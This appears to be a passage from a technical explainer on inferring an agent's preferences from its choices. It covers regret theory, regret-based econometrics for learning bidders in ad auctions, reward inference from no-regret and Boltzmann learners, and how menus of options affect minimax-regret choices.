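For example, let *Q* square each gap and keep its sign. A is 6 better than B in layout 1 and 4 worse in layout 2, so the agent prefers A when 36*p* > 16(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of layout 1. It switches from B to A at *p* ≈ 0.31, while a reward maximiser switches at 0.4. If *Q* cubes the gaps, the agent switches at about 0.23. As the power increases, the switching point approaches 0. In that limit the agent always takes A, as it would under minimax regret.

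At even odds, the agent prefers A if *Q*(6) > *Q*(4), which is true of every increasing *Q*. The same argument applies to any two options with two equally likely states. Expected utility, minimax regret and every version of regret theory then select the same option, provided the utilities are the same. Even bets between two options therefore won't help an observer distinguish these rules.

Uneven bets give more information, but a single switching point still doesn't separate *Q* from *u*. If the observer sees the agent switch at 0.31 and assumes that it maximises expected utility, she will infer that A's advantage in layout 1 is 2.25 times B's advantage in layout 2, when the true ratio is 1.5. If she also knows that three of the payoffs are worth 2, 0 and 4 to the agent, she will conclude that the fourth is worth 11 instead of 8.

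She can detect the error by comparing more outcomes. Under expected utility, the advantage of a large prize over a small one equals its advantage over a medium prize plus the medium prize's advantage over the small one. With a convex *Q*, it exceeds that sum. Such an agent may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when it chooses between them in pairs. No utility function can explain this cycle of strict preferences, because A would need a higher expected utility than itself. Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* later extended the theory to larger menus and showed that an agent with such preferences need not be exploitable through an endless series of trades.

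An agent can care a great deal about regret without showing it in pairwise choices. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, describe a version of the theory in which the value of receiving *x* and missing *y* is *u*(*x*) + *R*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)). Here *R* is the added pleasure or pain of the comparison. The agent compares this value with that of receiving *y* and missing *x*, which gives

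*Q*(*k*) = *k* + *R*(*k*) − *R*(−*k*)

Suppose *R*(*k*) = *k* − 0.05*k*², for gaps smaller than 10. An outcome 6 worse than the alternative then produces regret of 7.8, while one 6 better produces pleasure of only 4.2. The squared terms cancel in the formula for *Q*, leaving *Q*(*k*) = 3*k*, so the agent makes every pairwise choice exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, even though it weights regret more heavily than the corresponding pleasure.

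### Random regret minimisation

The same cancellation occurs in a model that transport researchers use for choices without any uncertainty. A traveller may know exactly how long each route takes and what it costs, and still regret that the faster one is more expensive. Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, gives option *i* the regret

*R*ᵢ = Σ Σ ln(1 + exp(βₘ(*x*ⱼₘ − *x*ᵢₘ)))

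The sums run over every rival option *j* and every attribute *m*, such as time or cost. The weight βₘ measures how much the traveller cares about the attribute, and *x*ᵢₘ is the amount of it that option *i* has. Each term is close to 0 when option *i* is much better than its rival on that attribute, and grows almost linearly with the gap when option *i* is much worse. The traveller chooses option *i* with probability exp(−*R*ᵢ) / Σ exp(−*R*ⱼ), where the sum includes every option in the menu.

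Economists' standard alternative is the logit model, which is the Boltzmann policy for a single choice. Its usual form gives each option a utility Σ βₘ*x*ᵢₘ. With two options, the two models are identical. To see this, write *z*ₘ = βₘ(*x*₁ₘ − *x*₂ₘ) for the advantage of option 1 on attribute *m*. Attribute *m* adds ln(1 + exp(−*z*ₘ)) to the regret of option 1 and ln(1 + exp(*z*ₘ)) to that of option 2. Since 1 + exp(*z*) = exp(*z*)(1 + exp(−*z*)), taking logarithms gives

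ln(1 + exp(*z*)) − ln(1 + exp(−*z*)) = *z*

The two regrets therefore differ by Σ *z*ₘ, as do the two utilities. The choice probabilities depend only on this difference, so both models give the same probabilities with the same weights.

Suppose route 1 is ten minutes faster than route 2 and costs €2 more, with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per euro. Route 1 has an advantage of 1 on time and a disadvantage of 0.8 on cost, so its utility is 0.2 higher. Its regret is 1.48, which is 0.2 lower than route 2's regret of 1.68. The utility and regret models both predict that the traveller takes route 1 about 55% of the time.

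With three or more options, the regrets no longer reduce to differences in utility, and the regret and utility models generally make different predictions. Chorus compared the models on four sets of travel and shopping choices. In the first, he left out every case with only two travel options, because the models make the same predictions there. The regret model fitted slightly better in three of the four sets and the utility model in the other.

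Although the models fitted about equally well, they could imply different preferences. One dataset covered 1,503 grocery trips in the Dutch province of Noord-Brabant. On trips held back for testing, the regret model gave the chosen shopping centre an average probability of 0.227, and the utility model gave it 0.224. But relative to the other attributes, the regret model gave grocery floor space roughly twice as much weight as the utility model did. Neither model explained the choices well, so the regret model's slightly better fit is little reason to prefer its account of what shoppers want.

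Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker (2014), in *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice modeling*, reviewed 43 comparisons of regret and utility models from 21 publications. Regret models, or hybrids of the two, fitted and predicted better in most cases, usually by small margins, yet the models often gave considerably different forecasts of market share. Only five comparisons used records of real choices. Almost all 43 tested the regret model against the simplest utility model, in which each attribute has a constant weight, so a more flexible utility function might have done as well.

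Chorus and colleagues say the regret-minimisation model is better seen as a model of how choices depend on the menu of options than as a contribution to research on regret. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that travellers anticipate regret. In *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation*, Talebi (2024) points out that, more generally, nobody observes the parameters behind real choices. A bad fit may be due to the model, the survey design, the sample size or the respondents. Talebi therefore recommends testing methods on simulated agents whose parameters are known.

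### Measuring utility and regret separately

To predict what a regret-minimising agent will choose, an observer needs to know its utility function, its attitude to regret, and its reference set (the options against which it measures regret). Views differ on how much of this belongs to the agent's objective. On Bell's account, avoiding regret is something a person wants, so the attitude to regret is part of the objective. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe another view, on which regret is an irrational influence that an adviser should remove before using someone's utilities to recommend a decision. An observer cannot settle this from choices alone, but choices can help to separate the utility function from the attitude to regret.

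Bleichrodt and colleagues developed a method that measures *u* first, without assuming anything about the shape of *Q*. Each option pays one amount if a chance event occurs and another if it does not, and both options depend on the same event. In the first stage, the event has a probability of one third. One option pays €200 if it occurs and €100 if not. The other pays *x*₁ if it occurs and €40 if not. A computer varies *x*₁ to find the amount at which the person switches from one option to the other. At that amount, regret theory implies

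⅓ *Q*(*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(200)) = ⅔ *Q*(*u*(100) − *u*(40))

The computer then replaces the €200 with *x*₁ and looks for a new amount, *x*₂, in the other option. The right-hand side of the equation stays the same, so *Q*(*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)) must equal *Q*(*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(200)). Because *Q* is increasing, the two utility gaps are equal. Repeating the procedure gives a series of amounts separated by equal steps in utility. The median amounts were €200, €390, €610, €810, €1,000 and €1,220.

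The second stage uses these amounts to measure *Q*. One option pays €200 if the event occurs and *x*₁ if not, while the other pays *x*₂ if it occurs and €200 if not. The computer varies the probability *p* of the event until the person is indifferent. At that point, *p* times *Q* of two steps equals (1 − *p*) times *Q* of one step. If *Q* of one step is set to 1, *Q* of two steps is (1 − *p*)/*p*. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent at *p* = ⅓, so *Q* of two steps would be 2. Further questions use *x*₂ and *x*₃, then *x*₃ and *x*₄, and so on.

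The participants were 82 students in Rotterdam. Each received €10, and one in ten also played out one of their choices for real money. Bleichrodt and colleagues excluded 16 students who were extremely averse to risk and 10 who chose clearly inferior options, which left 56. Twenty-nine of these had concave utility, meaning each extra euro was worth less than the last, and 11 had convex utility. The median utility function was close to a straight line.

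For *Q*, 30 students were classified as convex, 12 as concave, 14 as mixed and none as linear. The absence of linear classifications is weak evidence against expected utility, because the criterion for linearity required at least 12 of 20 differences to be exactly zero. An expected-utility maximiser who made small errors would almost certainly have failed it.

| Gap in utility | Median *Q* | *Q* under expected utility |
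|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 1.53 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 steps | 3.18 | 4 |
| 5 steps | 4.33 | 5 |

From the third step on, each step adds more to *Q* than the one before, as regret aversion predicts. But the second step adds only 0.53, about half as much as the first, and 41 of the 56 students showed this initial concavity. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that small stakes may not provoke regret, or that students started from a probability of 50% and did not adjust it far enough. Over the whole range, the convexity of the median curve was only just statistically significant. It lost significance when the researchers also removed the 16 students most inclined to take risks, to balance the cautious ones already excluded.

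A more serious problem appeared when Bleichrodt and colleagues checked consistency by measuring *Q* of two steps again with different amounts. For the median student, one option paid €810 or €610 and the other €1,000 or €200. Under regret theory, the first measurement implied that students would be indifferent when the probability of the higher payoff was about 0.60. The median answer was 0.74, which makes *Q* of two steps about 2.8 instead of 1.5. The expected-utility value is 2, so *Q* is concave over that range according to the first measurement and convex according to the second.

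They attribute this to students treating the guaranteed €610 as a starting point and seeing the €200 as a loss. That is how people choose in prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains. A later experiment also had mixed results. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) found that most people were averse to regret, but did not find the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts.

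The measurement of utility is more reliable, because the first stage is also valid under prospect theory, and expected utility is the special case in which *Q* is linear. An observer who can set the amounts and probabilities may therefore recover an agent's utility function without knowing which of these three rules it follows.

Even a perfect measurement of *Q* would not show why large gaps count for more. In salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer introduced in 2012, an agent gives too much weight to the states where the payoffs of two options contrast most, because those states draw its attention. Herweg and Müller prove that this is a special case of the general form of regret theory, so regret theory can explain every pairwise choice that salience theory predicts. The corridors are a simplified example. Squaring the gaps of 6 and 4 is the same as multiplying each gap by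 its own size, so an agent that is especially averse to large misses would make the same choices as one that pays more attention to the layout where the corridors differ most.

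## What can be inferred from an agent that is still learning?

The methods described so far assume that the agent's policy has settled. While an agent is learning, its policy changes, and some of its choices are experiments that it will not repeat. An observer who treats those experiments as a settled policy will infer preferences that the agent doesn't have. One way to avoid this is to assume something about how well the agent learns, usually that its hindsight regret is small, without specifying how it learns.

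### Small regret as an assumption

Suppose an agent chooses one of *k* actions in each of *n* rounds. Write *u*ₜ(*a*) for what action *a* pays in round *t*, and *a*ₜ for the action the agent takes. Its average hindsight regret is

(1/*n*) ( maxₐ Σ *u*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*ₜ) )

where the sums run over all the rounds. The first term is what the agent would have earned by taking the best single action every time. The agent is a no-regret learner if this average tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, requires an algorithm to achieve this for every sequence of payoffs, including one that an adversary selects.

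Some sensible algorithms fail this test. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent always takes the one with the higher total payoff so far. In each round, an adversary who can predict the agent's choice gives that action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1. The agent earns nothing, but sticking with either action would have earned 1 in about half the rounds, so the average regret stays at about one half. Hartline shows that an adversary can do this to any deterministic algorithm.

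A standard solution is exponential weights, in which the agent takes each action with probability proportional to (1 + α)^*U*, where *U* is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and α is a learning rate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and α is well chosen, the expected average regret after *n* rounds with *k* actions is at most 2√(ln *k* / *n*). With two actions, this bound is 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000.

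The observer doesn't need to know whether the agent uses this algorithm, because many others also achieve low regret.

### The rationalisable set

Search engines auction advertising positions each time someone runs a search. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and each winner pays, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine knows the bids, clicks and prices, but not what a click is worth to each advertiser.

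Economists usually infer a bidder's valuation by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy is the best response to the others'. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) argues that this is unrealistic in a market where conditions change constantly and bidders keep adjusting. It assumes only that an advertiser has little regret, meaning that it did nearly as well as it would have done with the best fixed bid. This assumption is weaker because bidders in equilibrium also satisfy it.

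If a click is worth *v*, the advertiser's payoff is *v* times its clicks minus their cost. Let Δ*P*(*b*) be the change in its average number of clicks if it had always bid *b*, and Δ*C*(*b*) the change in its average cost. Its average regret is at most ε if, for every possible bid *b*,

*v* Δ*P*(*b*) ≤ Δ*C*(*b*) + ε

The rationalisable set contains every pair of *v* and ε that satisfies all these inequalities. The inequalities are linear, so the set is convex, and for any given ε the possible values of *v* form a single interval.

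Suppose an advertiser received an average of 50 clicks a day for €50. A fixed high bid would have brought 80 clicks for €110, and a fixed low bid 30 clicks for €20. If the advertiser has no regret, the 30 extra clicks from the high bid can't be worth more than the extra €60 they would have cost, so a click is worth at most €2. The 20 clicks it would have lost with the low bid must be worth at least the €30 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least €1.50. If the observer allows a regret of €6 a day, the range widens to between €1.20 and €2.20.

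Now suppose the high bid would have cost only €80. With no regret, a click would have to be worth both at most €1 and at least €1.50, which is impossible. The smallest regret that fits the data is €6 a day, which implies that a click is worth €1.20. If the observer allows regret of up to €12 a day, any value from €0.90 to €1.40 fits the data.

The observer must therefore decide how much regret to allow before she can say what a click is worth. She can't determine that amount by collecting more data, but more data will help her locate the edges of the set. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that the estimated set converges to the true set almost as fast as an estimate of the value converges under the equilibrium assumption.

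They applied the method to one week of data from nine advertising accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software placed the bids. For each listing (an advertisement paired with a search term), they selected the value with the smallest relative error δ. An error of δ means that the advertiser earned a fraction 1 − δ of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

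Advertisers typically bid about 60% of the inferred value. Almost 30% of the listings in an account had an error below 0.0001. Some of these listings had negative regret, which is possible because an advertiser that varies its bid at the right moments can beat every fixed bid. The errors for the rest were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.4.

Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the larger errors as a sign that the bidding software was still learning. But errors could also occur because the value of a click changed during the week, or because the advertiser wanted something other than clicks. Nobody outside the firms knew the true values, so the Bing data couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

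### Tests against known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on participants whose values they had assigned. They divided 120 participants into groups of five, and each group took part in 1,500 simulated advertising auctions over 25 minutes. Each player was randomly assigned a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half the groups used the payment rule common among search engines, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which it is always best to bid one's true value.

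The players never reached an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often, even when they knew their value and the best strategy was to bid it. But their regret still fell. In the second half of the session, they earned 10 to 20% less than the best fixed bids would have earned, depending on the version of the experiment.

Losses varied widely around this average. Players with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%. Players with low values should have accepted the worst advertising positions, but they tended to bid too much. Since the values were random, differences in education or ability can't explain this. Nisan and Noti suggest that players found it frustrating to keep losing.

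The overbidding distorted the estimates because the min-regret method selects the value that gives a player the least regret, so high bids raise its estimate of what a click is worth. Under the search engines' usual rule, it overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. An agent with a low value and high regret can behave like one with a higher value and low regret. Both combinations of value and regret belong to the rationalisable set, but the method always selects the one with lower regret.

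Even so, the method was at least as accurate as the alternatives. Its overall error under the usual rule was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from the 30.6% method was statistically significant. Under the VCG rule its error was 23.4%, the same as from averaging each player's bids.

The min-regret method uses only the lowest point of the regret curve. In a companion paper, Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, use the whole curve. They average over all the candidate values and give less weight to those with more regret:

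*v̂* = Σ *v* exp(−*c* · regret(*v*)) / Σ exp(−*c* · regret(*v*))

The sums run over the candidate values. The constant *c* determines how quickly the weight falls as regret rises. As *c* grows, the estimate approaches the min-regret estimate, and when *c* is close to 0, it is nearly the unweighted average of the candidates.

Their example comes from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which people played simple games 200 times. One player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The table shows how often each outcome occurred and the first player's payoffs, one of which is hidden and labelled *x*.

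| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | *x* (7% of rounds) | 0 (4% of rounds) |
| Down | 9 (61% of rounds) | 10 (28% of rounds) |

In equilibrium, Up and Down must earn the first player the same on average, which implies that *x* is about 13.7. If *x* is 13, the player earned an average of 9.20 and would have earned 9.32 by always choosing Down, which the min-regret method counts as a regret of 0.12. No other whole number gives a lower regret.

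However, the regret curve is much steeper above its minimum than below it. Below the minimum, reducing *x* by 1 adds only 0.07 to the regret, because the player received *x* in 7% of rounds. Above it, raising *x* by 1 adds 0.61, because the player passed up *x* in 61% of rounds. A value of 10 therefore implies a regret of 0.33, while a value of 17 implies 2.08. With *c* = 3, the quantal-regret estimate is 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

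The advantage extended beyond this game. Nisan and Noti hid each payoff in turn in 108 sessions of such games and reanalysed their auction experiment. The table shows the root-mean-square errors, in points for the games and coins for the auctions.

| | Equilibrium | Min-regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Auctions, VCG rule | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
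| Auctions, usual rule | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Some of the improvement may come from the range of candidates, which ran from 0 to 22. The midpoint was close to the average payoff, so a method that pulls its estimates towards the middle had an advantage. Nisan and Noti report that the method still did well with wider ranges. But the min-regret method was more accurate when they pooled the data from both players and used the fact that, in some games, one player's gain is the other's loss.

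*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) estimated the same hidden payoffs using four models of imperfect choice instead of assuming that players minimise regret. In one model, players follow Boltzmann policies and allow for each other's mistakes. In another, they respond to a small sample of their opponents' past moves. All four models gave better estimates than Nash equilibrium. They came close to the true payoff more often than the quantal-regret method did, but they also made more large errors, so their mean squared error was higher. Good payoff estimates from a regret-based method are therefore weak evidence that people choose by minimising regret.

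### What a no-regret learner leaves hidden

An observer of an auction knows everything about an advertiser's payoffs except the value of a click. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who knows much less. The learner receives a reward after each action, but the observer sees only the states and actions. At every step, the observer must predict the reward function or, in tasks with several states, the action values *Q*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether the observer's average error tends to zero, and they measure that error in three ways.

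The most lenient measure is the best-response distance, which is the true reward lost by taking the action that looks best under the prediction. A stricter one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the Boltzmann policies for the predicted and true rewards. The strictest is the largest error in the predicted reward of any action.

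They apply these measures to a no-regret learner and to a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy, which means that it learns the true rewards but keeps making mistakes. The results are the same for tasks with one state and tasks with several.

| Can the average error tend to zero? | No-regret learner | Learner converging to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Yes | Conjectured |
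| KL divergence between policies | No guarantee possible | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any action's value | No guarantee possible | Yes |

A learner that always takes action 1 is enough to prove the negative results. With two actions, it has zero regret whether their rewards are (1, 0) or (1, 0.5), and the observer sees the same behaviour in both cases. Her safest prediction for action 2's reward is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in either case, however long she watches. Predicting a Boltzmann policy is no easier, because with a noise parameter of 1 an agent would take action 1 73% of the time under the first rewards and 62% under the second.

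A learner that never tries action 2 couldn't know that action 1 is better, but a learner that tries each action once and then keeps to the better one also makes the same choices under both reward functions. Its total regret is never more than 1. The observer learns that action 1 is at least as good as action 2, which is all she would learn from an agent that never makes mistakes.

The positive result for no-regret learners does not require the observer to find out anything about the learner's aims beyond which action it prefers. At each step, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for the action the learner has just taken and 0 for all the others. Anyone who acts on these predictions copies the learner one step late and so, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, loses at most 1 more than the learner does. This is the same empty objective as the bottle cap's, except that it is updated after every action.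 Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing the best action may be of little practical use, and that one might want a reward function that still leads to the desired behaviour in a different environment.

They extend the copying strategy to tasks with several states, where the observer copies the learner's last action in each state. They only outline this argument, and they don't address the possibility that an observer who copies old actions will reach different states from the learner.

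The rationalisable set was more informative in the auctions than for the learner that always takes action 1, because only the auctions had prices that the observer knew. If an advertiser turns down 30 extra clicks that would have cost €60, the observer can compare that choice with a known sum of money.

Knowing the learning algorithm would also help. Suppose the learner uses exponential weights with α = 0.1 and sees the rewards of both actions, whichever one it takes. After ten rounds, it takes action 1 with probability 72% if the rewards are (1, 0), but only 62% if they are (1, 0.5). An observer could tell these two cases apart by watching many copies of the learner from the start. The negative results apply to an observer who knows only that the learner's regret is small.

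### A learner that keeps making mistakes

In the other model, the learner estimates the reward for each action at each step, and takes action *a* with probability proportional to exp(β *R̂*ₜ(*a*)), where β is the inverse of the noise parameter λ. The learner's estimates may be wrong at first, but their total error must grow more slowly than the number of steps, for example with the square root of that number.

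The observer can recover the rewards by treating the learner's past choices as if they all came from one Boltzmann policy. If *p*(*a*) is the share of past steps on which the learner took action *a*, her prediction is

*R*(*a*) = (1/β) (log *p*(*a*) − average of log *p* over all actions) + σ/*k*

Here *k* is the number of actions and σ is the sum of their rewards, which the observer has to fix by convention. If the learner takes action 1 on 73.1% of steps and action 2 on 26.9%, the reward gap is 1 when β is 1, as it was for a settled agent. If σ is also 1, the predicted rewards are 1 and 0. If the rewards were 1 and 0.5, the learner would take action 1 less often, so the observer can distinguish these two cases, which was not possible with the no-regret learner.

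The formula gives the early, badly informed choices as much weight as the later ones, but their influence fades as the number of steps grows. Suppose the learner believes for its first 100 steps that the two actions are equally good, and then learns the true rewards of 1 and 0. The observer's expected estimate of the gap between the rewards is about 0.89 after 1,000 steps and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so her average error tends to zero.

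The guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action, and it weakens as the rarest action becomes rarer. With β = 10 and a reward gap of 1, a learner that knows the rewards takes the worse action about once in 22,000 steps. The observer would have to wait a long time to see it once, and much longer to estimate how often it happens. She also has to know β, for the same reason that she had to know λ when the policy was fixed.

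In a task with several states, the observer fixes the sum of the action values in every state by convention, then recovers *Q* rather than the reward function. Watching the agent learn therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture bounds on how quickly the error falls that would not depend on how rare the rarest action is. The proved result already implies weaker versions of these bounds after the learner has tried every action, because if the observer's error for every action is small, the action that looks best to her can't be much worse than the true best one, and the two Boltzmann policies can't be far apart.

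A learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy is a no-regret learner only if all its actions are equally good. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, it keeps losing an average of 0.27 per step indefinitely. If β rises as the agent learns, so that it eventually stops making mistakes, the observer gets less and less evidence about the worse actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy is a poor model of people with limited abilities, because it eventually estimates every reward perfectly and still doesn't act on what it knows.

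### Bidding and pricing algorithms

Most direct tests of these methods involve people. Evidence about artificial agents comes mainly from online markets, where the agents' true objectives are unknown, so researchers have to judge an inferred objective by how well it predicts behaviour.

In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) estimated how much bidders valued a click, using two weeks of Bing data covering thousands of bidders. A simulation system supplied the clicks and prices each bidder would have had at other bids, which are needed to calculate regret. They used quantal regret because the min-regret estimates varied more from day to day and implied less plausible amounts of bid shading.

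A bidder's value alone doesn't predict its next bid, so they also estimated how each bidder adjusts its bids. In their main model, the bidder moves its bid in the direction that would have raised its last payoff, by an amount proportional to how steeply the payoff was rising. This model predicted bids about as well as machine-learning methods that extended past patterns when the market stayed much the same, and significantly better when the market changed. It also did better than a model in which bidders always choose the best response to the previous round.

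Predictions improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that bidders value being seen as well as being clicked on. They regard this as strong evidence that visibility is part of the bidders' objective. If they are right, earlier estimates of the value of a click may have included some of the value of being seen. But the visibility term could also be capturing the effect of something else that the simpler model omitted, and they say that their models could be wrong and still be useful for prediction.

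The value inferred from a bidding program's choices is the value per click that makes its bids look sensible. This could differ from what a click is worth to the advertiser if the advertiser configured the program badly.

Regulators have a related problem with pricing algorithms. According to Hartline, the standard no-regret algorithms lead to competitive outcomes, but experiments with other learning algorithms have often produced prices above the competitive level. Some of those algorithms learned to reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, and others overpriced because of statistical errors. A regulator therefore has to check whether a pricing algorithm has low regret instead of assuming that it does.

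Hartline describes how he and his co-authors extended the rationalisable set to pricing. Their approach uses a stricter kind of regret, with a larger reference set. It also allows for algorithms that observe only what their chosen price earned, not what other prices would have earned. The analyst must then estimate the missing results, which is possible if the algorithm tries enough different prices and the analyst knows the probability with which it chose each one. The developer of an artificial agent may be able to supply those probabilities, but nobody could do so for a human seller.

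The seller's costs now take the place of the value of a click. Suppose an algorithm sells 50 units a day at €10, and would have sold 90 at €9. If each unit costs the seller €4, it makes €300 a day and could have made €450, so its regret is €150 a day. If each unit costs €7.75 or more, it has no regret about not charging €9. The same prices can come from a low-cost seller that keeps its prices too high or from a high-cost seller that competes as hard as it can. A regulator who knows the costs can measure the regret, and one who is sure the regret is small can estimate a range for the costs, but the prices and sales alone don't determine either.

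## How does the set of options used for comparison change the answer?

To calculate an agent's regret, an observer has to decide what to compare the agent's payoff with. The comparison was with the best corridor on the menu for the corridors, and with the best fixed bid for the advertisers. A different reference set can change what a regret-minimising agent does. It can also change which objectives the observer infers from the same behaviour.

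### Adding an option that the agent does not choose

Suppose we add a third corridor, C, to the maze with corridors A and B. C gives a reward of −4 in layout 1 and 10 in layout 2, and the two layouts are equally likely.

| | Payoffs in layouts 1 and 2 | Expected reward | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 8, 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Corridor B | 2, 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
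| Corridor C | −4, 10 | 3 | not on the menu | 12 |

C raises the best payoff in layout 2 from 4 to 10, which adds 6 to the regret of both A and B in that layout. A's largest regret therefore rises from 4 to 10. B's regret in layout 2 rises from 0 to 6, so its largest regret stays at 6. An agent that uses minimax regret switches from A to B, although it never takes C. A reward maximiser takes A from both menus.

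An observer who sees only the choice from three corridors can explain it without referring to regret. If the agent's utility from a payoff *x* is −exp(−0.3*x*), the expected utilities are about −0.55 for A, −0.43 for B and −1.68 for C, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes B. The observer will conclude that the agent is averse to risk. An agent that compares only the corridors' worst payoffs would also take B.

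But both of those agents would also take B when C is closed, whereas the regret-minimising agent takes A. Unless A and B have exactly equal expected utility, no single utility function explains both of the regret-minimising agent's choices, whatever it believes about the layouts. A would need a higher expected utility than B when C is closed and a lower one when C is open.

*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of rule. A preference order can represent an agent that maximises its worst-case expected utility, because adding or removing options never changes how the agent ranks the others. To represent a regret minimiser, we need a choice function, which lists the selected options for each menu separately.

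The observer could still assume that the agent maximises utility, but with more than one utility function. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) considers explanations of this kind, in which different orderings of the options account for choices from different menus. However, if she allows a new ordering for every menu, the explanation is empty because it would fit any behaviour.

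### The axiom that minimax regret drops

The switch from A to B breaks an axiom that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under one version of this axiom, an agent that picks an option from a menu must also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The agent in the maze picks B from three corridors but not from two.

Anderson and Zachary (2022) prove in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that other regret-based rules, like minimax regret, can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Their result covers any agent that has at least three options and minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of its regrets in the different states. If such an agent's choices satisfy IIA, it chooses exactly as if it were maximising expected reward for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

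This is because a third option can raise the regrets of the other two by the same amount in any one state, as C does in layout 2. Under IIA, such a change must never reverse their ranking. Only rules that take a weighted average of the regrets always satisfy this condition, and minimising average regret is the same as maximising average reward. In the maze, C raises A's average regret from 2 to 5 and B's from 3 to 6, so A still ranks above B.

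If an agent measures regret against its current menu, its choices either depend on the options it didn't choose or can't be distinguished from reward maximisation. Varying the menu is therefore a natural test for regret.

The test can be more specific, because minimax regret is sensitive only to certain options. Stoye (2011), *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, replaces IIA with weaker axioms. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts one of them, independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this axiom, adding an option that is not strictly the best in any state cannot change the choice unless the agent picks the new option. For example, a corridor that yields 1 in layout 1 and 3 in layout 2 is worse than A in layout 1 and worse than B in layout 2. The agent still takes A when this corridor is added.

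In the decoy effect, a shop adds an inferior version of one product, and more customers buy the better version. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret can never produce this effect, and proposes a rule that compares each option with the worst payoff available in each state instead of the best. Under that rule, A and B tie when they are the only corridors, because each is the worst in one layout. Once the (1, 3) corridor is added, B is at least 1 better than the worst in both layouts, while A is still the worst in layout 2, so the agent takes B. An observer who sees an inferior option change an agent's choice should therefore look for an explanation other than minimax regret.

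Stoye also uses failures of IIA to detect what an agent is unsure about. If each option's payoff is the same in every state, minimax regret selects the option with the highest payoff, and unchosen options make no difference. Unchosen options affect the choice only when the agent faces uncertainty that it does not reduce to a single set of probabilities. In *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, Hayashi (2008) gives axioms for a broader family of regret-averse agents that also consider how likely the states are.

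Because minimax regret is sensitive to unchosen options, it can be manipulated. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly the best in at least one state, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a new option. The new option has to do extremely well in that state, so that every existing option's largest regret occurs there, and badly elsewhere, so that the agent doesn't choose it. They are concerned with public planning. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to decide each year which network projects to start, and a firm might influence that decision by submitting a project it doesn't expect anyone to approve. An observer who doesn't know about the extra proposal would misread the planner's priorities.

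### A preference for the middle option

Random regret minimisation, the model of travel choices, depends on the menu in a different way. Suppose three routes score (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) on comfort and speed, and the traveller gives both attributes a weight of 1. Each route has a utility of 4, so the logit model predicts that the traveller takes each route a third of the time.

In the regret model, the middle route is 2 points behind each rival on one attribute, and each gap adds about 2.1 to its regret. The (4, 0) route is 2 points behind one rival and 4 points behind the other, which adds about 2.1 and 4.0. Attributes on which a route is ahead also add small amounts, bringing total regret to 4.5 for the middle route and 6.3 for each extreme. The traveller therefore takes the middle route about 75% of the time.

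If only the middle route and one extreme are open, the regret and utility models agree, and the traveller takes each route half the time. An observer who fitted a logit model only to the three-route choices would give the middle route a utility about 1.8 higher than the others, and might explain this as a preference for balance. She would then predict that the traveller takes the middle route 86% of the time when one extreme closes.

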